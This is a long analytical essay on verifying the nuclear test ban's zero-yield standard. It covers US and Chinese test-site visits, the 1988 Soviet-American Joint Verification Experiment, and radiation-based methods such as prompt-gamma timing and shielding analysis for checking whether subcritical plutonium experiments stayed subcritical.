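The visit let the guests check the accusation that the United States was about to resume full-scale testing. They saw the tower for Icecap, a test planned for 1993, still standing over its 1,600-foot shaft, but workers had stripped out the diagnostic cables. A fenced yard held weather-worn equipment and spools of cable, which the NNSA keeps because a presidential order requires it to be able to test within 36 months. The yard showed no sign of recent work, and the big cranes that once lowered instruments into the shafts were gone from the site. Several of the experts estimated that a fully instrumented test would take at least three years to prepare, although a crude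 demonstration test could come sooner.

This is strong evidence against imminent full-scale testing. But a rival needed this part of the tour least, because the same experts thought foreign governments would easily detect preparations for such a test from outside.

The 16-ton chemical explosion of 18 October took place in P-Tunnel. Kimball took the walk into the tunnel as further confirmation that the explosives had been chemical. The visit does give this some support, because a nuclear explosion of that size would have left fresh fission products in the rock, yet the hosts led visitors in on foot six weeks later. But the NNSA had released radioactive tracers in the same explosion, so a visitor would have needed a detector to tell the tracers from fission products. Neither Kimball nor the NNSA mentions any visitor carrying one.

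The group then spent nearly two hours in PULSE. They walked over metal seals in the tunnel floor, which cover boreholes from some of the early subcritical experiments. A seal shows that somebody used and closed the hole. The debris underneath still contains evidence of how much fission took place, but visitors can't determine the amount by looking at the seal.

In the "zero room", where the recent experiments take place, NNSA officials answered questions about the Cygnus X-ray machine. The intact room shows that no explosion of several tons has taken place there since Cygnus was installed, because one would have wrecked the room and everything in it. The steel vessel gives a tighter limit, if one believes that each experiment took place inside one, because no vessel survives a blast far above its design load. But this limit is still well above the legal one. In Jones and von Hippel's model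 experiment, the largest hydronuclear yield adds only 7 percent to the energy of the chemical explosive. A vessel with a modest safety margin would contain the experiment with or without that yield, and the room would look the same afterwards.

The guests also saw tunnels under construction for the Scorpius and ZEUS machines. I think this was the most useful part of the underground tour for a foreign analyst, because satellites can detect signs of digging at the surface and the tour explained it, though the explanation could be incomplete.

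Timing limits all of these observations. The NNSA conducted its next announced subcritical experiment on 14 May 2024, between the last two tours. The November guests had seen the laboratory about six months earlier, and the July guests came to the site eight weeks later. Even a guest in the control room on the day would have seen only a closed vessel and whatever the hosts put on the screens. The officials and physicists on the tour discussed how radiation measurements could settle the matter but took none.

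### Americans at Lop Nur

American weapons scientists have had a similar experience as guests. The first was Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979 and accepted an invitation to China on condition that he could see the Lop Nur test site. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew walked through the tunnels in 1982, talked to the drillers and picked up some pieces of drill core, which the hosts let him take home. Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects how much of an explosion's energy turns into seismic waves, so the samples could improve American estimates of Chinese yields. No guest in Nevada is known to have brought back comparable data.

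The better-documented visit took place in June 1990. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) is an interview with two of the five visitors: John Hopkins, who had run nuclear tests in Nevada, and Terry Hawkins, an intelligence analyst. Hawkins tried to pace out a test tunnel without anyone noticing, but the general beside him smiled and offered to tell him the length in metres. Hopkins and a third visitor, Danny Stillman, had been pacing it too. Hopkins also counted the diagnostic cables coming out of one or two shafts.

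They cared about distances because engineers bury a larger explosion deeper. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, gives the rule that the Chinese used for vertical shafts in granite:

$$D = 120\,Y^{1/3}$$

where $D$ is the depth in metres and $Y$ the yield in kilotons. Turned round, $Y = (D/120)^3$, so a shaft 600 metres deep suggests a test of up to about 125 kilotons. The cube makes the estimate sensitive: a 5 percent error in depth becomes about 15 percent in yield. In a horizontal tunnel the visitor must also know the shape of the mountain, since what contains the blast is the rock overhead.

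Visitors to a site used for exploding whole weapons can therefore learn something about yields by pacing out distances. The method is no use at PULSE. By the Chinese rule, PULSE's depth of 960 feet (293 metres) would suit a test of about 15 kilotons. Nevada's softer rock needs a different factor, but no plausible factor would let a visitor infer a yield limit of a few kilograms from depth.

The hosts also controlled what the visit conveyed. Hopkins remembered that the buildings smelled of fresh paint on the morning the Americans arrived, and that the Chinese hinted at better questions when their guests failed to ask the right ones. He thought they wanted to deter the United States by showing how capable they were. Reed considers that motive too, and the possibility that Chinese scientists were watching the Americans' faces for clues, but thinks the hosts most likely wanted professional respect.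 None of these motives required the hosts to lie, but they did mean that the guests saw only what the hosts selected.

A visit by Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, is a better example of what hosts can leave out. In the first week of October 1994, he and four colleagues visited the Chinese weapons laboratories at Mianyang as guests of their director, Hu Side. Their hosts talked about wanting a few more tests before a ban. That same week, the laboratories exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hecker did not know about the test, and although all five visitors were experienced in weapons work, they did not learn of it from the visit. China had not promised to stop testing, so the test broke no commitment.

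Von Hippel (2020), in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*, cites a book by Reed and Stillman and writes that Los Alamos physicists visited Lop Nur ten times between 1990 and 2001. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts only six Americans who ever went officially, namely Agnew and the party of 1990. The figure of ten probably refers to Stillman's trips to China as a whole. According to *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, in Engelsberg Ideas, the Chinese invited him to their weapons facilities at least ten times, and Coll (2001) counted nine trips by the summer of 1999, covering nearly all of those facilities. On this evidence, ten is about right for visits to the Chinese weapons complex but almost certainly too high for Lop Nur. The date of the 1990 visit is also uncertain, since Reed puts it in the autumn.

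In February 1994 a Chinese delegation that included Hu Side and a general came to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and requested a tour of the Nevada site in return for the one China had hosted in 1990. The Department of Energy refused. According to von Hippel, the refusal came after the delegation had arrived, and its members received briefings at Livermore instead. The United States had not exploded a weapon for more than a year by then, so the visitors would have seen a largely idle site. It seems a poor trade to have given up reciprocity to keep them out, and von Hippel reports that the Chinese have since wanted the United States to go first.

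The idea of reciprocal visits returned in 2026. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for exchanges with China. China had raised the idea first, in meetings earlier that year, and the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) adds in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the two sides also discussed test sites, but that the contacts were informal and Reuters could not confirm them. Presidents Trump and Xi did not discuss the subject when they met in September, according to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) from the Russian agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

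Guancha also reports that China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing in March 2026. If the talks with Washington lead to similar tours, these may improve relations, but they will not show what happens in a tunnel at Lop Nur. Getting China to accept monitoring instruments is harder than arranging tours. Fine Day Radio's *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that Beijing refused to allow seismic equipment as close to its site as the United States permits near Nevada.

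### The dispute over 150 kilotons

Rivals have only once measured each other's explosions at the test sites and got a working treaty as a result, and that case began with an argument about seismology. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified it for sixteen years. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. Lewis names a 240-kiloton explosion at Novaya Zemlya in June 1978 as one of the first to raise doubts. The treaty stayed in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon puts it in a piece collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

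Both governments could detect such explosions with ease. They disagreed about how large they were. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with a relation of the form

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

where $m_b$ is the magnitude measured from waves that have travelled through the Earth's interior, and $b$ is roughly 0.75. The constant $a$ depends on the rock around the explosion and on the mantle beneath it. American scientists knew $a$ well for Nevada, where they knew the yields. But the mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave energy, whereas the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, transmits it well. An explosion there therefore looks larger from a distance than an identical one in Nevada.

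If an analyst underestimates the difference in $a$ by 0.3 magnitude units, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of $10^{0.3/0.75}$, or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of nearly 380. American agencies corrected for the effect, but they and outside seismologists, including Sykes, argued for years about the size of the correction. To work out $a$, the Americans needed to measure the yield of an explosion at Semipalatinsk by some independent method. They had not done so, and more stations would not have settled the argument.

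### The Joint Verification Experiment

Soviet and American weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with this problem. At the Washington summit that December, their governments agreed to design a joint experiment, which Reagan Library (1988) describes as a step towards effective verification of the 1974 treaty. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. It provided for one nuclear explosion at each country's test site, and both countries would measure both explosions with their own equipment.

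On 15 July 1988, American aircrews loaded 130,000 pounds (59 metric tons) of equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to captions in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. An 11-ton container of recording instruments went too. Most of the equipment was for CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion by the speed at which its shock wave moves through nearby rock.

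To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole roughly ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the nearest point. A recorder at the surface keeps sending electrical pulses down the cable. Each pulse reflects from where the cable is crushed, and its return time gives the length of cable still intact. That length shrinks as the shock spreads, and analysts can use the geometry of the two holes to convert it into the radius of the shock front at each moment.

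A more powerful explosion drives the front outwards faster. In the simplest model, with energy $E$ released at a point in uniform material of density $\rho$, the radius after time $t$ is

$$R = \xi \left(\frac{E}{\rho}\right)^{1/5} t^{2/5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{\rho R^5}{\xi^5 t^2}$$

where $\xi$ is a number close to 1. Real rock is not so simple, and the analysts had to use its measured properties and choose the right part of the record. But the fifth power shows why the visiting team needed so much local information. If they have the distance between the holes wrong by 2 percent, the yield is wrong by about 10 percent. They had to survey the holes themselves and study the rock, and no photograph or guided tour would have given them what they needed.

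The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with a Soviet team present. The second, Shagan, followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014), a reposted article that draws on participants' recollections, says that people from 18 organisations were in the Nevada control bunker and that both sides were satisfied. Seismic stations in both countries recorded the explosions, and the two governments gave each other the yields of a few earlier tests. Each country now had seismic records of explosions at the other's site together with their yields, which it had previously lacked.

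The scientists on each side also had secrets to keep. CORRTEX helped protect them because it measures the rock rather than the device. A photograph in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows Soviet and American specialists standing beside the test container at Semipalatinsk before it went down the hole. They could see the container and verify where it went, but they did not need to see the device inside. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan called the method effective and nonintrusive and said that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

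The measurement was not entirely "nonintrusive", because a cable near a nuclear explosion also picks up an electromagnetic pulse, and the first microseconds of that pulse can carry information about how the device works. The verification protocol that came out of the experiment therefore allowed the host to fit equipment that blocked such signals. To guard against extra sensors hidden in the visitors' instruments, the protocol also required the visitors to bring two identical sets. The host picked one for the measurement and could take the other apart.

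Some participants valued the contact between the two teams more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said on the day of Kearsarge that the most important result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories, likewise put the trust that developed between the teams above the technical results. I don't doubt them, and these contacts did lead to much wider cooperation in the 1990s. But the Senate had been asking about yields, which friendship between physicists would not have established.

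### The protocol and ratification

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the new protocol in June 1990. It required advance notification of tests. If the planned yield was above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock and the hole. Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield on site with the cable method and record the explosion at three designated seismic stations inside the testing country. The Americans had wanted the cable method and the Soviets had preferred seismology, so the protocol included both. The Senate approved ratification unanimously that September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

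By then the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never got to use their new rights at a Soviet explosion. The Soviet and then Russian side could still use its rights in Nevada until the United States stopped testing in September 1992. The effort ended a dispute that had lasted for more than a decade, but the protocol has no long record of routine use to learn from.

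### What subcritical experiments lack

Lewis proposes the 1988 experiment as a model. The United States and Russia would each confine their subcritical experiments to one laboratory, in Nevada and at Novaya Zemlya respectively, and let the other check that only permitted work took place there. Parts of the 1988 arrangement would transfer quite easily, including the rule that both sides do the same thing at both sites. The practice of providing two identical sets of instruments and letting the host choose one would work for radiation detectors as well as for cable recorders.

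CORRTEX would not work for subcritical experiments. It tracks a shock wave, which in a subcritical experiment comes from the chemical explosive. If a hydronuclear test adds 7 percent to the energy of the blast, the simple formula above makes the shock radius at a given moment only 1.4 percent larger, and a visitor who does not know the exact explosive charge could not interpret that difference. In practice there may be nothing to measure, because the steel vessel keeps the shock out of the rock. Von Hippel puts the fission energy of a planned type of subcritical experiment at about 0.3 joules, whereas 150 kilotons is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ joules.

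The old 150-kiloton limit also left a margin for error. A measurement with an error of 30 percent can still show that a country is not testing at twice the limit, and a small overshoot would have had little military importance. The zero-yield standard has no such margin, since whether an experiment was legal can depend on a few nanoseconds.

A further difficulty, which I think gets too little attention, is that a joint subcritical experiment could not calibrate distant instruments as the 1988 explosions did. Once the Americans had good values for Semipalatinsk, their distant seismometers became more reliable for every later test there, including tests that no American attended. No distant instrument can detect whether a subcritical experiment stayed subcritical, so a visiting team that measured one shot would learn only about that shot. It would have to come back for the next one, or at least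 for a random sample.

Protecting secrets is also harder than it was in 1988. The visitors then measured the total yield, which both governments were willing to reveal and which could be measured from outside the container. In a subcritical experiment, visitors would need to measure how fast the neutrons die away. In the ZEUS shots, the weapons designers want to find out that same rate, so visitors would be asking for part of the experiment's result.

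Political conditions were also more favourable in 1988. Both governments wanted to bring a signed treaty into force, and the protocol gave each of them something in return for opening its site. Today the CTBT is not in force, and neither the United States nor Russia is bound by ratification. According to von Hippel, Russia refuses access to Novaya Zemlya until the United States ratifies the treaty.

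## Measuring radiation during the experiment

A visiting team can tell whether the plutonium in a subcritical experiment briefly went supercritical by measuring the neutrons and gamma rays that leave the metal, but not by measuring the shock wave. This prompt radiation comes out within microseconds and does not get through the rock, so the detector has to be in the tunnel during the experiment.

A detector can measure the total radiation, which gives the fission yield. Jones and von Hippel worked out this method in 1997. A detector can also record how the radiation changes over time, which gives $\alpha$, the growth rate whose sign determines whether the experiment is legal. A senior NNSA official suggested this second method in 2023.

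### From fissions to a detector reading

Jones and von Hippel proposed that an international organisation should place a detector about 2 metres from each experiment. To find out what it would record, they began with the largest hydronuclear test under the American definition, 1.8 kg of TNT equivalent. That is 8.4 million joules, or $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles). One fission of plutonium-239 promptly releases about 185 MeV, most of it carried by the two fragments of the nucleus. The number of fissions is therefore

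$$F = \frac{5.2 \times 10^{19}}{185} \approx 3 \times 10^{17}$$

Many of the neutrons and gamma rays never get out, because the plutonium and the explosive absorb them. Jones and von Hippel used MCNP, a Los Alamos program that follows simulated particles through a model one at a time, to see how many escape from a 5 kg plutonium ball inside 10 cm of explosive. The answer was about one neutron and one gamma ray per fission, with an average energy of about 1 MeV each. At 2 metres they have spread over a sphere with a radius of 200 cm, so the number crossing each square centimetre, called the fluence, is

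$$\Phi = \frac{3 \times 10^{17}}{4\pi (200)^2} \approx 6 \times 10^{11}$$

The model of the legal experiment is meant to give an upper limit, so every assumption errs towards more fission. It consists of a 7.5 kg ball of plutonium inside 25 kg of explosive, held at exactly $k = 1$ for a microsecond, or about 100 neutron generations. No real experiment could stay so close to critical for so long.

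If nothing else supplies neutrons, this ball has about a 20 percent chance of a single spontaneous fission during that microsecond. Even if one happens right at the start, it leads to 100 fissions, which release less energy than a trillionth of a gram of TNT. A detector with an area of 100 cm² would most likely record no neutrons.

Experimenters may also aim a neutron source at the plutonium. A commercial source can emit $10^8$ neutrons in a pulse, and Jones and von Hippel placed one half a metre from the centre of the ball. The result is easy to check roughly by hand. The ball has a radius of 4.81 cm, so the share of the neutrons that hit it is

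$$\frac{4.81^2}{4 \times 50^2} \approx 0.0023$$

This makes 230,000 neutrons. If each starts a chain with one fission per generation for 100 generations, there are 23 million fissions. The full simulation gave 15 million fissions, with an energy release equivalent to 0.09 micrograms of TNT, and 38 neutrons and 35 gamma rays per square centimetre at the detector.

| Experiment | Yield (TNT equivalent) | Neutrons per cm² at 2 m | Gamma rays per cm² at 2 m |
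|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, spontaneous fission only | under 1 picogram | under 0.0002 | under 0.0002 |
| Subcritical, external source, $k = 0.8$ | 2.3 nanograms | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Subcritical, external source, $k = 1$ (upper limit) | 0.09 micrograms | 38 | 35 |
| Implosion of deuterium-tritium gas, no plutonium | 6 milligrams | $9.2 \times 10^6$ | $8.7 \times 10^6$ |
| The same inside plutonium, $k = 0.8$ | 162 milligrams | $9.6 \times 10^7$ | $6.7 \times 10^7$ |
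| Hydronuclear test, 1 gram | 1 gram | $3 \times 10^8$ | $3 \times 10^8$ |
| Hydronuclear test, 1.8 kg | 1.8 kg | $6 \times 10^{11}$ | $6 \times 10^{11}$ |

An inspector would run the calculation backwards. With one escaping neutron per fission and $3 \times 10^{16}$ MeV in a gram of TNT, the yield in grams is roughly

$$Y \approx 4\pi d^2\,\Phi \times \frac{185}{3 \times 10^{16}}$$

where $d$ is the distance in centimetres. If the inspector has the distance wrong by 10 percent, the yield is wrong by about 20 percent. That would be a serious error in most measurements, but here the largest hydronuclear test produces 16 billion times as many neutrons as the upper-limit subcritical experiment, so even a crude instrument could tell them apart.

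The two rows with deuterium and tritium fill part of this gap. These gases fuse when an implosion compresses and heats them enough, and each fusion emits a 14 MeV neutron. According to abstracts from a 1992 conference at the Russian weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, the best Russian implosions of this kind had produced about $10^{13}$ fusions. American laboratories have done similar experiments, and Jones and von Hippel report that some people consider them legal under the test ban.

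If the gas is inside a plutonium shell, its neutrons cause a great many fissions even without a growing chain reaction. The model shell stays at $k = 0.8$, well short of critical, yet yields nearly two million times as much as the upper-limit case with a commercial source. Its detector signal would look much like that of a supercritical test of a sixth of a gram. Jones and von Hippel suggest also looking for fission products, which a pure deuterium-tritium implosion does not create. Their absence would identify a pure implosion, but a subcritical plutonium shell with the gas inside does produce fission products, so it would still be hard to distinguish from a small violation.

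### The detector

Jones and von Hippel chose a plastic scintillator, a block of plastic that flashes when radiation deposits energy in it. The plastic responds to both neutrons and gamma rays, and each flash lasts only about a nanosecond. A photomultiplier tube next to the block turns the light into an electrical signal.

Even so, the flashes come too fast to count. In the upper-limit subcritical case, 3,500 gamma rays hit a 100 cm² detector in one microsecond, or about one every 0.3 nanoseconds. The detector therefore has to run in "current mode", in which it measures the combined current from all the flashes. The shape of an individual flash can show whether a neutron or a gamma ray caused it, but in current mode the shapes blur together.

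The size of the current follows from a chain of losses and one enormous gain. In their example, a tenth of the radiation energy stays in the plastic, 3 percent of that becomes light, and a tenth of the light reaches the tube. A fifth of the light particles that get there release an electron, and the tube multiplies each electron a millionfold. One MeV of gamma radiation then produces about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ coulombs of charge. For the upper-limit experiment the average current is

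$$I = \frac{3 \times 10^{-12} \times 1.0 \times 35 \times 100}{10^{-6}} \approx 0.01 \text{ amperes}$$

This current is easy to measure, since the tube's own stray current is about a nanoampere. But beside a 1.8 kg hydronuclear test, the same detector would have to deliver more than 100 million amperes, so it would saturate almost at once. Jones and von Hippel wanted to cover yields from a tenth of a microgram to 10 grams, a factor of 100 million. The digital oscilloscope they mention records only 256 voltage levels, so covering that range would take at least four channels with different sensitivities. They suggest several photomultipliers set to different gains, plus a silicon photodiode, which has no gain, for the strongest signals. Above 10 grams, every channel might saturate. On their figures, that would be enough to prove a violation, but not to show how large it was.

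Several practical problems are worse at the low end. The commercial neutron source sends 200 neutrons per square centimetre straight to a detector 2 metres away, five times as many as the upper-limit experiment does, so the direct path needs shielding. The chemical explosion also creates an electromagnetic pulse that tubes and cables pick up. Finally, many neutrons arrive late. Gamma rays take 7 nanoseconds to cover 2 metres and 1 MeV neutrons take about 150, but more than 30 percent of the escaping neutrons take 2 microseconds or longer. These slow neutrons carry little of the energy, so missing them changes the yield estimate only slightly.

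A simpler option uses no electronics. The visitors could leave film that darkens under radiation, or a metal foil that neutrons make radioactive, and analyse it after the shot. Jones and von Hippel also saw this as a backup in case the explosive destroyed the scintillator.

### Hiding a test behind shielding

A host who wanted to pass off a banned test as a legal one could surround it with material that absorbs the radiation. Jones and von Hippel simulated spherical shells of four materials up to 50 cm thick, the thickest they considered with a detector 2 metres away. The table shows how much each 50 cm shell reduces the energy that reaches the detector from a 1.8 kg test. The last column, which combines neutrons and gamma rays, is the closest guide to what a scintillator in current mode would register.

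| Shield, 50 cm thick | Neutron energy cut by a factor of | Gamma energy cut by a factor of | Combined energy cut by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium hydride | 8,240 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Titanium hydride | 43,500 | 31 | 63 |
| Steel, water and boron | 800 | 1,714 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 6.7 | 256 | 13 |

Each material has a weakness because neutrons and gamma rays are stopped in different ways. In lithium hydride, the hydrogen slows neutrons well because its nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron and takes up much of the energy in a collision. The lithium-6 then absorbs the slowed neutrons. But the atoms in lithium hydride are so light that about half of the gamma rays go straight through 50 cm of it. Lead stops gamma rays much better, but neutrons that strike its heavy nuclei produce new gamma rays, and most of the neutrons still get through. The mixture of steel, water and boron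 works best overall because it stops both kinds of radiation fairly well.

Even behind that mixture, a 1.8 kg test would deliver about 15 million times as much energy to the detector as the upper-limit subcritical experiment. To make the two look alike, a shield would have to reduce the radiation by ten orders of magnitude, far more than any of these does.

A layered shield could do better by combining a material that slows and absorbs neutrons with one that absorbs gamma rays. Jones and von Hippel estimated, without simulating it, that an optimised design might cut the radiation by roughly six orders of magnitude and so make a 1-gram test resemble a subcritical one. Based on their own fluences, the required reduction is somewhat larger, a factor of about 8 million. Making a 1.8 kg test look like a deuterium-tritium implosion would take a reduction of only four or five orders of magnitude.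 A declared programme of such implosions would therefore give a cheat far better cover than a programme limited to plutonium and a commercial neutron source.

A 50 cm shell of the steel mixture around the model assembly would weigh about seven tonnes, so visitors could hardly miss it if the host let them see it. But the host may have covered the experiment to protect its design, and visitors would then not know how thick the material inside was or exactly how far away the plutonium was. The steel vessels in use today alone cause little difficulty. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues model vessel walls 3 to 8 cm thick, and even 20 cm of the steel mixture reduces the combined energy by a factor of only about 16.

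Jones and von Hippel concluded that a violation of a gram or more would be difficult to hide. They acknowledged that smaller tests, which might still be illegal, could be too small to measure confidently. They also thought a layered shield might conceal 1 gram, so their confidence applies only to violations slightly larger than that.

### What the total leaves open

The upper limit of a tenth of a microgram assumes a commercial neutron source, and a stronger source raises the legal yield in proportion. Jones and von Hippel wrote that a pulsed reactor could deliver up to a million times as many neutrons in a microsecond. In their model, the yield of a strictly subcritical experiment could then reach about 90 milligrams. They doubted that anyone in the United States would get a licence to use a pulsed reactor for this, but thought other countries might.

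Later estimates have moved the same way. *Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2021) puts subcritical yields below a milligram. In their work on machine learning, de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues take 0.1 milligrams as typical, a thousand times the 1997 limit, and report that a subcritical test cannot yield more than a few tens of grams. The differences probably come mainly from the number of neutrons assumed to start the reaction, since the physics has not changed since 1997.

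This weakens the 1997 case against shielding. Fifty centimetres of the steel mixture would make a 1.8 kg test look like one of about 1.6 grams, which is still an obvious violation on the 1997 figures. But *Verification technologies for the zero-yield standard*, a CTBTO conference poster by de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues, shows that a test with a yield of 1 gram could be subcritical or supercritical, depending on how many fissions the neutron source initiated, while one with a yield of 1 kg could only be supercritical. A host with a single thick shield could therefore reduce a banned test's apparent yield to a level that doesn't reveal whether the test was supercritical, as long as the visitors knew nothing about the source.

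If inspectors can examine the neutron source, the host will find it much harder to blame that source for the fission yield. Scaling up the 1997 model implies that an external source half a metre away would have to emit about $2 \times 10^{15}$ neutrons to produce a yield of 1.6 grams of TNT equivalent from a subcritical ball. That is nearly twenty times the output Jones and von Hippel allow for a pulsed reactor. Deuterium-tritium gas inside the plutonium would be more efficient, but would still require about ten times the record number of fusions reported in 1992. A team that knew what equipment was in the tunnel could reject either explanation.

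### Watching the radiation fall away

When outside experts visited Nevada in November 2023, Marvin Adams, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes, suggested a different measurement. According to Kimball, Adams thought the most reliable approach would be to look for a very rapid drop in neutrons and gamma rays, which would show that there was no self-sustaining chain reaction. *Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry* (De Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer, 2024) proposed the same principle and tested it in preliminary simulations. If the rate of prompt gamma rays increases, the chain reaction is supercritical, and if it decreases, the reaction is subcritical.

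The NNSA plans to use the same principle in its ZEUS shots. Once the burst of neutrons is over, the number of neutrons in the plutonium follows $e^{\alpha t}$ for as long as $\alpha$ stays roughly constant, and so does the gamma-ray reading:

$$R(t) = C\,e^{\alpha t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(R_2/R_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the readings at times $t_1$ and $t_2$. The constant $C$ includes the strength of the burst, the distance, the shielding and the efficiency of the detector. It cancels out of the ratio, so an inspector doesn't need these quantities here, as they would to calculate a yield. With a generation time of 10 nanoseconds, an assembly at $k = 0.95$ has an $\alpha$ of −5 per microsecond, and its signal falls to 61 percent of its initial value in 100 nanoseconds. At $k = 1.05$ the signal would rise to 165 percent in the same time. A shield that stops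 99.9 percent of the gamma rays weakens both readings equally and leaves the slope almost unchanged, provided enough gamma rays still get through.

The measurement therefore directly tests whether an experiment meets the legal criterion. A 1-gram test behind a layered shield might have the same total output as a legal experiment, but its signal would still rise before falling.

There is a complication while the burst lasts. If the source adds $S(t)$ neutrons per unit of time, the equation becomes

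$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \alpha N + S(t)$$

and the signal can rise even though $\alpha$ is negative. A rising signal proves supercriticality only after the source has stopped. This rules out the commercial source from the 1997 calculation, whose pulse lasts 3.5 microseconds, longer than the period of interest. *DPF Test Conditions*, an official American study for experiments that use this technique, calls for a short, intense burst that arrives at a precise time during the implosion.

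### Experience with the timing method

Physicists have used the principle for decades. In 1957, *Pulsed Neutron Experiments with Fast Assemblies* described firing repeated neutron bursts into subcritical assemblies of enriched uranium and tracking how the number of neutrons leaking out fell over time. The experimenters could combine results from many bursts because the assemblies stayed still, but an implosion can be measured only once.

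The weapons laboratories have been working towards that harder case. In *Results of Three Neutron Diagnosed Subcritical Experiments*, Gomez, Koehler and colleagues (2019) tracked the decay of neutrons and gamma rays from three stationary assemblies of highly enriched uranium with nanosecond resolution. Their simulations agreed well with the data over the decay times they expected to matter most, but differed significantly earlier and later. Agreement improved greatly when they reduced one standard value for neutron scattering from uranium-235 to 80 percent of its usual size. This also matters for verification, because a host and a visitor might disagree about a tail in the signal, and neither could settle the dispute with the computer model alone.

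A later report, *NDSE Static Series V & VI Test Results* (2020), covers further uranium measurements in Nevada, meant to develop a precise way to measure $k$ in objects where it is near 0.95. By then the laboratories had completed six series with a deuterium-tritium source. These results show that the technique works on stationary uranium close to critical, but not how well it works on plutonium while explosives crush it inside a steel vessel.

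The equipment for the real experiments is much larger than the detector in the 1997 proposal. Baker, Schwellenbach and colleagues describe a wall of 151 detector elements, about 3 metres across and 20 metres from the plutonium, in *Detector Wall Research for Fast Gamma Signal Detection*. The distance gives the gamma rays time to arrive well before the neutrons. At 2 metres, 14 MeV neutrons from the source arrive only about 33 nanoseconds after the gamma rays, and slower fission neutrons spread across the part of the signal that matters. At 20 metres the gap is about 330 nanoseconds, so the wall can record the fall in gamma rays before the fastest neutrons arrive. The elements respond within about 5 nanoseconds.

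Moving ten times further away also makes the gamma rays a hundred times sparser, which is why the wall has to be so big. With the commercial source and an assembly at $k = 0.8$, the 1997 figures imply that only about 560 fission gamma rays would cross the whole wall, many of them undetected. Weapons designers need a far stronger burst to get a precise curve. An inspector who only wants to know whether the signal rises or falls could use a much weaker burst, but it would still have to be short.

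The inspector would also need to know that the neutron burst came at the right moment and that the record covers peak compression. A falling signal shows only that the plutonium was subcritical while the detector was recording. If the host fired the burst too early, the neutrons might almost die out before the metal reached its greatest density. If the detector started too late, it might record only the end of a supercritical test, when the signal also falls because the metal is flying apart. Also running a total-output detector would help, since a large amount of fission outside the recorded period would still show up in the total.

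### What a host would give away

In an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2023), *Managing an Arsenal Without Nuclear Testing*, the NNSA's Jill Hruby described putting radiation monitors inside the chamber so that other countries could check for a sustained chain reaction. Hruby was confident that this would not reveal weapon designs, because the experiments used samples of material and not weapons.

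That describes Rebound fairly, but it fits poorly with the experiments for which the laboratories are building the timing equipment. *DPF Test Conditions* states that these experiments should improve understanding of "primary performance", or how the first stage of a warhead works, and Baker and colleagues write that accurate gamma measurements will inform the "dynamic performance of device design". A full curve of $\alpha$ would show a foreign designer how close the plutonium came to criticality and how quickly it approached and moved away from that point. If the visitors also knew when the detonators fired, they could work out how long the implosion took.

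The total-output method reveals less, but it can still reveal $k$. In a subcritical assembly, each neutron from the source starts a chain whose average length is $1/(1-k)$, or 5 generations at $k = 0.8$ and 20 at $k = 0.95$. Visitors who knew the strength of the source, its position and the size of the plutonium could therefore estimate $k$ from the total number of fissions. But they also need information about the source to tell whether a yield of a gram is legal, so disclosing it would make the total both more convincing and more revealing.

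Timing offers a better solution to this problem, because the legal question concerns only the sign of $\alpha$. A smaller detector wall would record fewer gamma rays and give a less precise slope. At $k = 0.95$, a 20 percent error in $\alpha$ changes the inferred $k$ by only 0.01, leaving it clearly below 1. The host could limit the visitors to a measurement of that precision and keep the precise curve for its own designers. The visitors would still learn roughly how close the experiment came to critical, and the closer it came, the more precise their measurement would have to be.

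## Measuring the debris afterwards

The prompt radiation ends within microseconds, but inspectors can still measure the debris months later. Many of the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive, and a sealed containment vessel keeps these fission products with the remains of the plutonium. Inspectors can measure the gamma rays from the fission products and calculate the number of fissions, and from that the yield.

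### A milligram of yield in half an hour

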